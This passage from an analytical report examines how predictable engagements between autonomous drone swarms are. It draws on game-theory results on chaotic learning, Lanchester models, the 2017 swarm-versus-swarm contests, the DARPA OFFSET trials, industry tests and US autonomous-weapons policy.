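If a tie scores nothing for either player, the two players' habits cycle in regular patterns. Sato and colleagues then gave one player a small gain from ties at the other's expense. With a gain of 0.25, three of the five starting points they tabulate led to chaos, and with 0.5, four did. Regular paths lay arbitrarily close to chaotic ones, so nobody could tell from an arbitrary starting point which kind would follow. Even when the path was unpredictable, each player's long-run average score in these games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, was the same as if both had chosen their moves at random with equal probability.

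Sato and colleagues argue that studying an opponent's habits may not keep a player ahead, because a cleverer opponent can exploit any regular pattern in how that player learns. They conjecture that two sufficiently good learners will either settle into an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, or behave chaotically.

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011; journal version 2013) studied games with 50 possible moves and randomly drawn payoffs. Learning mostly settled down when one player's gain was nearly equal to the other's loss and both players forgot the past quickly. It was often chaotic when the players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. In some cases, so many quantities varied independently that no reasonable amount of past data would allow a forecast.

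Two swarms trying to destroy each other have nearly opposite interests, which on Galla and Farmer's results should make learning more stable. But Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove that a standard learning method that never discounts old results is chaotic in zero-sum games, even though its average over time approaches equilibrium. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022), which studies players competing for shared resources such as roads, finds that with some forgetting, chaos begins only when players react much more strongly to differences in payoff. Stability therefore depends on both the degree of opposition and the length of memory.

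Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, show that the same standard learning method is chaotic in a non-negligible share of all two-player games. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, find that in complicated games the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, find that games with many players are often unlearnable even if each player has only two moves. A hundred drones that each learned separately might resemble such a game, while two swarms that each followed one shared policy would be closer to a two-player game.

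These results concern strategies that change over many rounds of play. Galla and Farmer's equations, for instance, assume that players revise their strategies slowly compared with how often they play. If engineers train a swarm in simulation and then freeze its software, it doesn't learn during a battle, so chaotic learning is no reason to think that a single battle is unpredictable. It may still mean that nobody can forecast which tactics the two sides will have reached after a year of software updates. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) leaves open whether such learning rules describe how real players learn and whether experiments could detect the chaos.

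### Chance, sensitivity and ignorance of the opponent

Someone with both swarms' programs could distinguish chance from sensitivity by rerunning the battle from an identical start. If chance plays a role, the winner can differ between runs. If the programs use no chance and are merely sensitive, the same side wins every time, but adding one drone may change the winner. More accurate measurements make a sensitive battle more predictable, but in a chaotic system the improvement is slow. In Vinyard's example, each additional decimal place of accuracy extends the prediction by about three steps.

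Even with equations as simple as Lanchester's, a commander who doesn't know how effective the opponent's drones are may be unable to predict the winner. With 25 red drones against 20 green ones, red wins if the drones are equally effective, but green wins if each of its drones is more than 1.56 times as effective as a red one.

For swarms with fixed programs, prediction is hardest when the sides are nearly equal, or when a small difference in numbers or timing can push one of them across a threshold. If the swarms learn from each other, prediction also gets harder over repeated encounters. Coupling alone does not make prediction hard, since all these models include it, even the one that can be solved with a pocket calculator.

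## The live contests of 2017

Real swarms have to launch their aircraft one at a time and keep them in radio contact with each other once airborne. In the live-fly contests of 2017, which used real aircraft and simulated weapons, these two constraints affected the fighting at least as visibly as tactics did. Lanchester's equations leave out both, because the forces in them are in place from the first moment and receive every radio message.

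The contests took place at Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in California with restricted airspace. The US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey had already used the base to learn how to fly many aircraft at once.

### From six aircraft to fifty

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) reported that its group flew six aircraft together in December 2014, nine in February 2015, 12 in April and 20 in May. In the flight of 20, the aircraft formed smaller groups that each chose and followed a leader. Timothy Chung, who ran the project, said that flight regulations held him back more than technology did. He already wanted a contest of 50 aircraft against 50, in which universities would play a form of capture the flag and rewrite their code as they went. The group reached 30 aircraft in July 2015 and 50 on 27 August, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous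 UAVs in Flight* (2015).

Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016), in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, describe how the flight of 50 worked. The aircraft was the Zephyr, a foam flying wing 1.45 metres across, which the team built mostly from hobby parts and tried to keep below $1,000 apiece. An autopilot keeps the Zephyr flying, and a second computer, about as powerful as a smartphone, controls where it goes. Each aircraft broadcasts its position over Wi-Fi ten times a second and uses the others' broadcasts to maintain its own map of the swarm. It follows whichever member of its group is highest according to that map, so the aircraft all pick the same leader without a vote as long as their maps agree.

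In earlier flights, operators who handled aircraft one by one became overloaded and tired, and the group could not fly more than five or six aircraft that way. For the flight of 50, the group split the work between two people, one who monitored the health of the aircraft and one who gave orders to the whole swarm. Each order went out as a single broadcast, and the aircraft then divided the tasks among themselves. The crew kept separate radio links to individual aircraft for emergencies. When one Zephyr behaved oddly, the crew took it out of the formation manually, landed it and launched another.

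Most of the work was on the ground. At 20 minutes of checks per aircraft, a single crew would have needed over 16 hours to prepare 50. The group cut the checks to under ten minutes per aircraft and ran three stations in parallel. It prepared 68 aircraft because it expected, from experience, that one in four would be unfit to fly. Launches were 33.5 seconds apart on average, so it took more than 28 minutes to launch the whole swarm, and the batteries lasted about 50 minutes. All 50 aircraft were in the air together for nine minutes and 45 seconds.

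### Ten against ten in November 2016

On 3 November 2016 the group tested ten aircraft against another ten. Duane Davis of the Naval Postgraduate School said the group had turned to competition to get people to invent new swarm behaviours. In the game he described to the school, each swarm tries to land aircraft near the other's flag and protects its own flag by "tagging" incoming aircraft in flight.

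Don Davis of the Georgia Tech Research Institute said that the February flight was, as far as he knew, the first experiment in which two autonomous swarms flew against each other with no human control beyond high-level commands. The Naval Postgraduate School had flown ten drones against ten three months earlier, in November, which complicates claims that the February flight was the first. The November test seems to have been in-house, however. The school's *ARSENL Team Advances Team vs. Team Swarm Research* credits the test to the school's own team and names no rival, although it also mentions help from other institutions.

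Two narrower claims fit the dates better. Ray Buettner of NPS called the February flight the first dogfight between swarms run by different forms of artificial intelligence, and Kevin DeMarco of Georgia Tech called it the first contest of its kind between universities. So the earliest known flight of one swarm against another took place in November 2016, and the earliest between teams that had each written their own software took place in February 2017. Only the second kind of flight bears on whether a designer can predict a fight without the opponent's program.

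### The flight of 9 February 2017

Both teams flew Zephyrs, so neither had a faster or more agile aircraft. They differed in the software that chose tactics, divided the work and handled communications. Each team launched ten aircraft, but two had technical trouble at launch, which left ten against eight, according to Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills*. The plan had been for 50 a side. Navy official Ryan Fitzgerald told Defense Daily that NPS reduced the number because bad weather was coming.

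Every aircraft had the GPS positions of all the others, including its opponents. Georgia Tech expected cameras, radar and other sensors to supply this information in future. To score, an aircraft had to get behind an opponent, as in a dogfight. The weapons were virtual, and a computer on the ground used the aircraft's positions to determine whether an attack would have succeeded. Software flew every aircraft within set boundaries, while safety pilots stood by to take over any that did not fly as intended.

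Chung, who had by then moved to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the tactics to the Naval Postgraduate School. The aircraft chose as leader whichever was best placed to engage an opponent, and each kept reassessing its place in the hierarchy. They then moved singly or in groups into attacking or defensive patterns.

The teams flew three sorties to compare algorithms. Buettner reported one win, one tie and one loss for NPS. Fitzgerald, speaking a week after the flight, said that NPS had won. Buettner's account is more credible because it is more detailed and less flattering to his own school, though Fitzgerald may have been counting something other than sorties.

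Georgia Tech normally tests its tactics in three steps:

1. It tries them on a simulator that runs 30 times faster than real time.
2. It runs the promising ones in a more detailed simulation, with the full software on the same computers that the aircraft carry.
3. It flies them.

The team also shortened this cycle to fit into a day at the airfield. DeMarco said he and his colleagues could write new code at Camp Roberts and e-mail it to Georgia, where support staff checked it on powerful computers and sent it back for the team to load into the aircraft. In the previous section's models of learning opponents, strategies change slowly over many rounds of play. Here a team could change its program between sorties.

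### The Service Academies Swarm Challenge

DARPA's own contest followed in April, with more than 40 students from the US Military Academy (Army), the Naval Academy (Navy) and the Air Force Academy (Air Force). They had about eight months to prepare, and before the event no team had flown more than four aircraft at once.

Two teams at a time played capture the flag in a "battle cube", a block of airspace 500 metres on a side and 78 metres above the ground. Each team had 20 fixed-wing aircraft and 20 quadrotors, which are small helicopters with four rotors. From these it could field a mixed swarm of up to 25 in each of two 30-minute rounds. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017) lists three ways to score:

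- hit an opponent's aircraft in flight with a virtual weapon (an air-to-air tag);
- land an aircraft on the opponent's flag, a large inflatable target on the ground;
- launch as many aircraft as possible, as quickly as possible, and keep them up as long as possible.

The results come from DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017).

| Date | Team | Fixed-wing | Quadrotors | Air-to-air tags | Landings on flag | Points |
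|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Air Force | 10 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 58 |
| | Army | 15 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 30 |
| 24 April | Navy | 11 | 9 | 16 | 5 | 70 |
| | Army | 17 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 37 |
| 25 April | Navy | 20 | 10 | 19 | 6 | 86 |
| | Air Force | 18 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 81 |

In the last match, each team flew 30 aircraft and kept five of them circling in reserve, so 25 fought 25. The lead changed four times. Steven Walker, DARPA's acting director, said that to his knowledge nobody in the agency had flown swarm against swarm on this scale before.

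The point totals rose with each match, which DARPA attributes to the teams' growing experience. Much of the rise came from an increase in the number of aircraft, from 40 to 45 to 60. Points per aircraft rose only from 2.2 to 2.4 to 2.8.

### Why fast launching decided the first match

Army took an early lead in the first match. DARPA says that Air Force's ability to build up a larger swarm quickly then proved decisive. Both teams flew 20 aircraft that day, so Air Force's swarm could have been larger only while Army was still launching its aircraft.

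A difference in launch speed can leave one of two equal fleets badly outnumbered for a while. Michael Day of Georgia Tech, who helped run the event, said a crew could spend no more than about 30 seconds on each aircraft. A team that keeps to this has 20 aircraft in the air after ten minutes, while a team that takes 45 seconds has 13. If these groups fought by Lanchester's square law, about 15 of the 20 would survive, and the slower team's last seven aircraft would then arrive one by one to face them. The Challenge counted tags, so this is only an illustration.

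The rules also awarded points for launching aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air. These points may account for some of Air Force's margin, but not all of it, because Air Force also made 13 air-to-air tags to Army's six, with fewer fixed-wing aircraft. In Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, Don Davis likewise concludes from the event as a whole that the team that got into the air first had an advantage.

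This was largely a contest between ground crews. People prepared and launched the aircraft, and anyone timing the launches could have seen the imbalance build. The contest provides little evidence about how two programs behave when they meet, but it suggests that the side with more aircraft in the air at a given moment has an edge, as Lanchester's equations imply.

In the second match, Navy flew 20 aircraft against Army's 25 and won by almost two to one. If the two sides had been equally effective, Kearney and Martin's version of Lanchester's model would have given Army about a 90 per cent chance of winning. The drones were physically the same, but the teams did not use them equally well. Navy made 0.8 air-to-air tags per aircraft and Army 0.32, so by this crude measure Navy's aircraft were two and a half times as effective. In Lanchester's model, a side with 20 aircraft needs to be only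 1.56 times as effective to beat 25. The model could therefore have predicted the winner, but only if its user already knew how effective each team was.

DARPA also reports that fixed-wing aircraft dominated the second match and that quadrotors made only one air-to-air tag. Navy won despite having 11 fixed-wing aircraft to Army's 17.

### How the swarms responded to each other

In these contests, each swarm steered in response to the other, at least at the level of single aircraft. In "Greedy Shooter", one of the tactics used in the Challenge, each aircraft pursues the nearest enemy and turns when it turns. The aircraft don't coordinate, so several may chase the same target. DeMarco put the tactic's success rate in simulation at 50 per cent. A second Georgia Tech algorithm lets the aircraft negotiate who takes which target, without a leader. Redder's later NPS thesis, *Trade-off Analysis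 of Large-Scale Swarm Engagements*, compared the Challenge's targeting methods in simulation.

None of this requires the swarm as a whole to recognise what its opponent is doing. DeMarco warned that many aircraft running simple algorithms can look more intelligent than they are. Georgia Tech also compared its swarm tactics with the old "wingman" method, in which two aircraft work as a pair, and found that this simple method had advantages over more complicated ones. In the Challenge, the human teams were also part of the response, because they sent commands and changed tactics during matches.

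The feedback from losses was mostly missing. At Camp Roberts a computer ruled on hits, and the aircraft that were hit stayed intact. The real losses, such as the two aircraft that dropped out in February, came from technical faults, not from the opponent. The contests therefore tested whether two swarms can chase and dodge each other, but they hardly tested what happens when each is destroying the other's aircraft.

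### How fast the exchange was

Encounters happened too quickly for anyone to steer 25 aircraft by hand. The NPS Zephyr cruises at 18 metres a second, so two flying head-on from opposite sides of the battle cube would meet in about 14 seconds. If 50 aircraft were spread evenly through the cube, each would have a space about 136 metres across, which a Zephyr crosses in under eight seconds. An operator would probably miss several dangerous approaches while noticing one, thinking about it and sending an order.

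Matches as a whole moved much more slowly. In the busiest match, the two teams made 37 air-to-air tags, or one every 97 seconds if both rounds lasted the full 30 minutes. A losing team had time to notice, choose another tactic and send it out, with most of the round left to benefit from the change. The four lead changes are what one would expect at that pace, though they could also have happened by chance between two well-matched teams.

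These contests also had someone with the authority to stop both sides, which Altmann, Sauer and Scharre all say is missing in war. DARPA ran the Challenge, the two teams were at the same base, and the game had fixed boundaries and a time limit. In February, safety pilots could take over any aircraft on either side. If a swarm had behaved badly, it might have spoiled a match, but the trouble had no obvious way to spread beyond the airfield.

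Under the second test, people could not usefully interrupt a single dogfight between two aircraft, but they could interrupt the engagement as a whole, partly because the rules gave them half an hour and the weapons destroyed nothing. A real attack may last only a few minutes, and a commander who has lost half his drones has fewer left for a second tactic.

### What the results can show about prediction

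Each pair of academies met only once, the mix of aircraft differed from match to match, and the students changed their tactics as they learned. Nine Navy wins in ten matches against Air Force with the same programs would suggest a fairly predictable contest, but a single win by 86 to 81 is compatible with almost any odds. Navy's advantage in tags was only one hit in the air and two landings on the flag.

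The teams finished in a neat order, with Navy ahead of both others and Air Force ahead of Army, but this could easily have arisen by chance. If each match had been a coin toss, there would have been eight equally likely sets of results. The teams would have beaten each other in a circle in two of them and finished in a neat order in the other six, so chance alone would produce a neat order 75 per cent of the time.

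The February sorties are no more informative. The teams used them to compare different algorithms, so a win followed by a loss may reflect a change of software as easily as luck. Launch faults also matter because, under Kearney and Martin's formula, ten aircraft beat eight equally good ones about 79 per cent of the time. The team with eight began at a disadvantage unrelated to either program.

Measuring predictability takes far more flights than anyone has made. It takes about 200 matches to distinguish a team that wins 60 per cent of the time from one that wins half, at the usual level of statistical confidence. Georgia Tech gives this as a reason to rely on simulation, where hundreds or thousands of runs can be completed in the time one flight takes.

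Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024), in *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, faced the same shortage when they wanted to train a program to recognise an attacking swarm's tactics from its movements. They retrieved and cleaned the Challenge's flight data but found only about ten engagements, with unexpected vehicle failures and communication problems mixed in. They judged the data of little value for their study and used simulated battles instead. They searched for other suitable public records of real swarms, found none, and concluded that such data probably does not exist.

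A commander would also have to predict the failures that made the recordings awkward to use. If two aircraft out of 20 fail at launch, as in February, the fight starts from a position that neither designer planned. But this is ordinary unreliability, which also affects a swarm with no opponent. The NPS group handled it in 2015 by preparing more aircraft than it needed. Don Davis said he was most surprised by how well everything worked at the Challenge.

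### How well the opponents knew each other

The contests were a mild version of the fourth test, because both teams knew the aircraft, the airspace and much of the technical background, though they may not have known each other's latest tactics. NPS and Georgia Tech had worked together since 2015. Day had been a researcher at NPS before he moved to Georgia Tech, and he co-wrote the paper on the flight of 50. Kevin Jones, the NPS group's lead aeronautical engineer, said the February event had shown that outside teams could write their own behaviours and load them into compatible software.

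The academies shared even more. DARPA supplied all of their hardware, much of their software and some example tactics. Georgia Tech built 144 aircraft for the event, coached the teams and lent them its simulator. Each academy could therefore practise against a fairly realistic stand-in for its opponents, with the right aircraft and plausible basic tactics, but without anything the other students had invented themselves.

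Real enemies also hide, whereas in the Challenge every aircraft had information about every other one. Georgia Tech's researchers acknowledged that this would not be so in combat. A swarm that has to find its opponent with cameras or radar will sometimes react to a drone that isn't there, or fail to react to one that is. The false alarm in Altmann and Sauer's imagined crisis begins with this kind of error. Shared GPS positions removed most of that risk at Camp Roberts, and with it one of the main ways two swarms might surprise their designers.

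### Sixty aircraft on one network

The final match produced an interaction that neither team had planned. DARPA reports that the large number of aircraft pushed its experimental network to the limit, making it harder for both teams to send commands and update their tactics.

Mike Clement, who built the network for the earlier NPS flights, compared a swarm to a room full of blindfolded people who avoid bumping into each other by calling out "Here I am!" As the room fills, the calls start to drown each other out. In the 2015 flight, each Zephyr was set to send ten position messages and two status messages a second. At that rate, 20 aircraft would send 240 messages a second and 60 would send 720. DARPA built custom networks for the Challenge, so the actual figures may have differed, but traffic still increased with the number of aircraft.

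Messages between aircraft had been lost even in flights without an opponent. In 2015, before the first launch, each aircraft sent ten position messages a second, and most aircraft received six to ten of them from each of the others. Once 25 were flying, almost no messages passed between them and the aircraft still on the ground. When all 50 were flying, the two groups of 25 received each other's messages only poorly, which Chung and colleagues attributed mainly to distance. When messages are lost, an aircraft estimates where the others have moved since their last message. The estimate should be accurate for an aircraft on a steady course but less so for one dodging a pursuer, so lost messages are likely to do more harm in a dogfight than in formation flying.

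In the Challenge, the network linked the two teams independently of their tactics. The rules gave both teams points for launching as many aircraft as they could. In the final, both launched every aircraft the game allowed, and each extra one added to the load on the infrastructure that carried their orders. Navy's launches could therefore make it harder for Air Force to change its tactics, and vice versa, even if their aircraft never came near each other. DARPA blames the total number of aircraft rather than either team, and does not say how many commands arrived late or not at all.

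This unintended link resembles what Perrow calls interactive complexity. It also tightened the coupling a little, because people had to send their orders to intervene over the same overloaded network. When those orders were delayed, each swarm kept following its previous orders for longer.

It still fell well short of a normal accident. DARPA reports no crash or runaway swarm as a result, and both teams went on scoring. The problem was also familiar, as the NPS group had been describing the difficulties of a crowded network since 2015. Separate channels for the two teams at Camp Roberts might have removed much of the link between them. Enemies would not normally share a command network, but they would share the radio spectrum, and each would have good reason to jam the other.

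## Field trials since 2017 and testing against a stand-in opponent

In November 2021 DARPA again had two separately programmed swarms operating at one site, this time working together. This was the last field experiment of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which DARPA started in 2017 so that small infantry units could use up to 250 robots when fighting in towns. Northrop Grumman built one swarm and Raytheon BBN the other, and both mixed small aircraft with ground vehicles. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a total of more than 300 vehicles.

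### Two swarms in one training town

The site was a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base in Tennessee and Kentucky, with 43 buildings in an area of about 350 by 285 metres. The robots had to map the town and find a high-value target while avoiding simulated hostiles, as Steinquest (2021) reported in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. Brown and Adams (2023) explain in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that DARPA put coded markers on walls and roofs to represent bombs, enemy fighters and useful information. Some markers could "neutralise" a drone, which then flew back to the launch area and stayed out of the game until a "mobile medic" revived it. Because the markers were fixed in place, this simulated enemy couldn't manoeuvre against the drones.

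For much of the experiment, only one team's swarm operated in the town at a time. In the final "joint shifts", both swarms operated at once, and each team received the positions of the other's vehicles. If the vehicles used those positions to avoid each other, the two swarms were dynamically coupled. But the teams were on the same side and had no reason to confuse each other's swarms. DARPA lists the combined operation among the programme's achievements and mentions no collision or loss of control, which is modest evidence that separately built swarms can share a small space when their teams cooperate.

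The joint shifts could have been much better evidence, but nobody had told the teams about them beforehand. Raytheon's team had therefore not adapted its logs, and afterwards its vehicles were hard to tell apart from Northrop Grumman's. Brown and Adams, who worked with the Raytheon team, left the joint shifts out of their analysis for this reason. Their congestion figures come from simulations and one flight day with a single swarm.

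### Congestion within one swarm

Brown and Adams count a drone as blocked when it cannot find a clear path. Before the experiment, they simulated 60 drones taking off to inspect 12 buildings, with 800 runs for each of two training towns. They varied the spacing between drones on the ground and the number of launch waves, which were 90 seconds apart. Wider spacing reduced the total time drones spent blocked. The effect of more waves depended on which buildings they had to inspect. For one set of 12 buildings, two waves were best and any more made things worse. For another set in the same town, three waves were better than two, and further waves made little difference.

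The two sets of buildings were spread across the town in much the same way, so this was hard to predict even for people who had all the software and faced no enemy. They could still find the best number of waves by running the simulation.

The flight data come from 16 November, when 74 of Raytheon's vehicles went out, many of them several times. In the first hour Brown and Adams recorded 241 blocks that lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds. They then simulated that day's mission plan 20 times, and the simulations averaged 203 blocks of up to 30 seconds. At the start of the mission the simulations averaged 38 new blocks, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the 31 in the real flight were within one standard deviation of the average. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the real drones flew extra sorties after the medic had revived them and the simulated ones did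 not.

The largest error in the simulations came from leaving out the adversary. In the simulations, many drones blocked each other around one building, but the real flight had no congestion there because DARPA had heavily fortified the building and its markers neutralised the drones that came near. Brown and Adams accept that nobody can know before a mission exactly how an adversary will affect the plan.

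The real drones cleared most blocks without help. Their software restarted its search for a path every ten seconds, and a quadrotor can hover while it waits. In Perrow's scheme, a process that can wait is loosely coupled, although the drones' battery life of 10 to 20 minutes limited the waiting here. The human commander also had time to help. Between the fifth and fifteenth minutes, he nudged some drones to a different height, stopped others and assigned new tasks.

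One person could command a very large number of vehicles in these trials. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that a single user controlled 174 of Northrop Grumman's, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Raytheon's operator had 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. An active opponent would probably lower these numbers. Taranta and colleagues cite a standard estimate, called fan-out, of how many similar robots one person can handle:

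fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long it takes to give it new instructions. If a robot needs ten seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person can handle 61 of them. If an enemy's moves make the robot's instructions out of date after one minute, the number falls to 7. Giving orders to whole groups lets one person handle more robots in both cases, but an opponent who keeps disrupting the plan still uses up the operator's time.

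### Lockheed Martin's wall of drones

In September 2026 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a test in which one swarm acted directly against another. The company had taken a defensive system called CARI (Coordinated Autonomous Remote Intercept) to T-REX, a US Army event for trying out new technology.

When CARI's radar detects an incoming "red" swarm, software triggers a launcher on a truck to release the defending "blue" drones. The software calculates a position for each blue drone in red's path, so that together they form a three-dimensional wall. If red moves, speeds up or splits, the software recalculates the positions and the wall changes shape. The operator can then switch to a mode in which blue drones lock on to individual red ones and intercept them. Lockheed Martin says that one person can manage the swarm, and that at T-REX the wall remained effective after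 two drones temporarily lost their connection.

This appears to be the only public account of the test, and it comes from Lockheed Martin, which wants to sell the system. The company doesn't say how many drones flew, how many times it ran the test, or how it judged the wall to be effective. The number of drones matters because losing contact with two would test a wall of six far more severely than a wall of sixty. Lockheed Martin reports that blue drones achieved a lock, which shows that they could intercept, but it doesn't claim that any of them hit a red drone.

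The most important missing details are who programmed the red swarm and whether it could react to the wall. Suppose red had been programmed to fly straight for 40 seconds, split in two, then speed up. Blue would still have had to do everything Lockheed Martin describes, but red would have flown the same route even if blue had never taken off. Testers could check this by flying red twice from the same start, once with the wall and once without. If red takes the same path both times, only blue is responding, and the test is not fully a swarm-versus-swarm engagement.

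CARI launches and reshapes the wall automatically, but the operator makes the switch to interception. If the radar detected red drones three kilometres away, flying at 30 metres a second, the operator would have at most 100 seconds, which is enough to make one decision about the whole swarm but not a separate decision about each drone.

### The Pentagon's Swarm Forge

The Pentagon tests commercial swarms through a programme called Swarm Forge. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing drone swarm crucible* (2026) reported in March that the programme was looking for new ways to find and destroy targets, and that companies would demonstrate their systems at a "Crucible" in June. Jamison's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office named 25 companies on 3 June for an event called Crucible 2. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, citing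 Bloomberg, says the Pentagon selected 27 for the programme.

None of these reports describes one company's swarm fighting another's. Lockheed Martin says it demonstrated offensive and defensive swarm software at the June Crucible, but doesn't say the two fought each other. RTVI describes an earlier test in which drones running Auterion's software made a coordinated attack on three inflatable tanks at a Florida National Guard base. It adds that Auterion was due to take part in another round in September. Auterion is competing with Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and others for the Pentagon's business, which doesn't require their drones to fight each other.

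Inflatable tanks are cheap, and they let a buyer give every company the same test. They can show whether a swarm divides up its targets correctly, but they can't dodge or shoot back, so they provide no evidence about how two swarms interact. Recent British trials don't provide that evidence either. Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, says the British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones to see whether such swarms could do typical battlefield tasks. It mentions no opposing swarm.

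### What a stand-in opponent can and can't show

Testers who want a moving enemy usually have to supply it themselves. At a US Army event called Warden, 17 companies tested lasers, radio jammers and an interceptor drone against more than a dozen types of drone flying mock attacks. One attack pattern used a swarm. The companies kept collecting data to improve their systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology*.

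Spending a week adjusting software to beat a stand-in opponent is a sensible way for a company to develop a weapon, but it makes the final results look better than they should. Each adjustment improves the software against the stand-in's particular attacks and may not help against an opponent that attacks differently.

A stand-in can match a real enemy's numbers and speed, and perhaps use captured aircraft, but its tactics are limited to what the tester's own side thought of. Even a stolen copy of the enemy's program could soon be out of date. During OFFSET's final experiment, Northrop Grumman wanted its aircraft to return to a set recovery point when their batteries ran low. Its engineers rewrote the tactic and checked it in simulation within two hours, and more than 70 aircraft flew with it the same day. An enemy could change its attack tactics just as quickly.

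Repeating the test helps only up to a point. If a swarm gets through 30 independent runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate against that opponent could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing it against 30 different opponents, drawn at random from a wide range of tactics, is better because the same limit then applies to its average failure rate across that range. But a competent enemy doesn't choose his tactics at random. If one tactic in a hundred defeats the swarm, he will look for it and, once he finds it, can use it every time.

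### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023), requires them to function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. A test in which the opponent flies a fixed route can't show this, because that opponent doesn't adapt. A summary of the policy, Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, says the weapons must also have demonstrated performance and reliability "under realistic conditions".

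The rule's strictness depends on what "function as anticipated" means. If designers have to anticipate how the battle will go, no test against a stand-in could be enough, and few weapons of any kind would pass. Under a narrower reading, the weapon has to attack only permitted targets, stay in its area and stop when ordered, whatever the enemy does. A swarm could lose badly to an unforeseen tactic and still meet this standard. The narrower reading is more practical, and it also addresses the accidents that worry Scharre most, in which a weapon attacks the wrong targets.

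The 2023 directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Breaking Defense quotes a clause that exempts weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. A swarm that shoots down enemy drones to protect its own drones would seem to qualify. There is a good case for the exemption, since nobody is aboard the targets. But if the main danger is an unplanned exchange between two swarms, the clause removes the approval requirement for the kind of weapon most likely to be involved in one.

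The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

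### Design limits that work against any opponent

Designers can't test the two swarms' programs together before a battle, but they can make the stand-in less predictable and set limits that hold whatever the opponent does.

The best stand-in opponent is a red swarm designed to win. Testers can have a separate team write its software and reward that team for beating blue, as the 2017 contests did in a mild form. They can also keep some red programs secret until the final test so that blue's designers can't adjust to them. Flying every variant would cost too much, but both OFFSET teams could mix real and simulated drones in one mission, so a few real red drones could fly with a hundred virtual ones. This method can still miss some interactions. In Raytheon's system, for example, the virtual drones never got in the way of the real ones, so a test would not show any congestion between them.

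Limits on area and time don't depend on predicting the fight. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and has ten minutes of battery left can travel at most nine kilometres through still air, however the enemy behaves. Designers can tighten this limit with a timer and a map of places where the drone may not go. Northrop Grumman's software at Fort Campbell treated power lines, walls and kerbs as no-go zones and planned routes around them. A map is less reliable than a battery, because it works only if the drone knows where it is. GPS errors at OFFSET reached five metres even without an enemy, and an enemy might jam or fake the signal. Limits also have a military disadvantage, since an opponent who learns where the boundary is can wait just outside it.

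In Perrow's terms, these measures loosen the coupling. A boundary stops trouble from spreading, and a timer ends an exchange that nobody managed to interrupt, but neither makes the fighting inside the boundary easier to predict.

A recall command lets people end the engagement early, if the order gets through. Raytheon's commander could stop a drone's task and send it back to the launch area, but the drones needed a clear line of sight to a radio mast, which buildings or trees could block. Designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact. If it goes home, an enemy can defeat the swarm with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can call it back. Lockheed Martin presents CARI's ability to hold its wall without two of its connections as a strength. That is a strength for a defence, but an order to withdraw might not have reached those two drones during that time.

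Even a recall that reaches every drone takes time. In Brown and Adams's simulations of Fort Campbell, new blocks became more frequent again between the 14th and 19th minutes, as drones came back to the launch area with low batteries or finished tasks. An order for the whole swarm to return at once would probably make this worse, and drones that have to hover while they wait to land use up the little battery they have left. Designers can reduce the problem by bringing the drones home in waves or giving them several landing sites. Either way, the commander has to send the order while the drones still have enough power to wait to land.

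## Simulations of swarms that follow fixed rules

In work from March 2026, Clark and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Santa Barbara, repeatedly simulated battles between two swarms that follow fixed rules. Using about 25,000 simulated battles, they found a short formula for the average share of attackers that survive.

### The rules of the simulated battle

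The attacking swarm is red and the defending swarm is blue. Both have the same thrust, drag and rules for staying together. Red drones head for the base and steer away from any blue drone within 6 units, while blue drones chase the average position of the red swarm and don't try to avoid red drones.

The program repeats four steps:

1. It adds up the forces on each drone and moves it a short distance.
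2. It points each drone's weapon at the nearest enemy, so several drones may aim at the same one.
3. It calculates each drone's chance of surviving that moment, which depends on how many enemies are aiming at it, how close they are and how good their weapons are.
4. It draws a random number for each drone and removes the unlucky ones.

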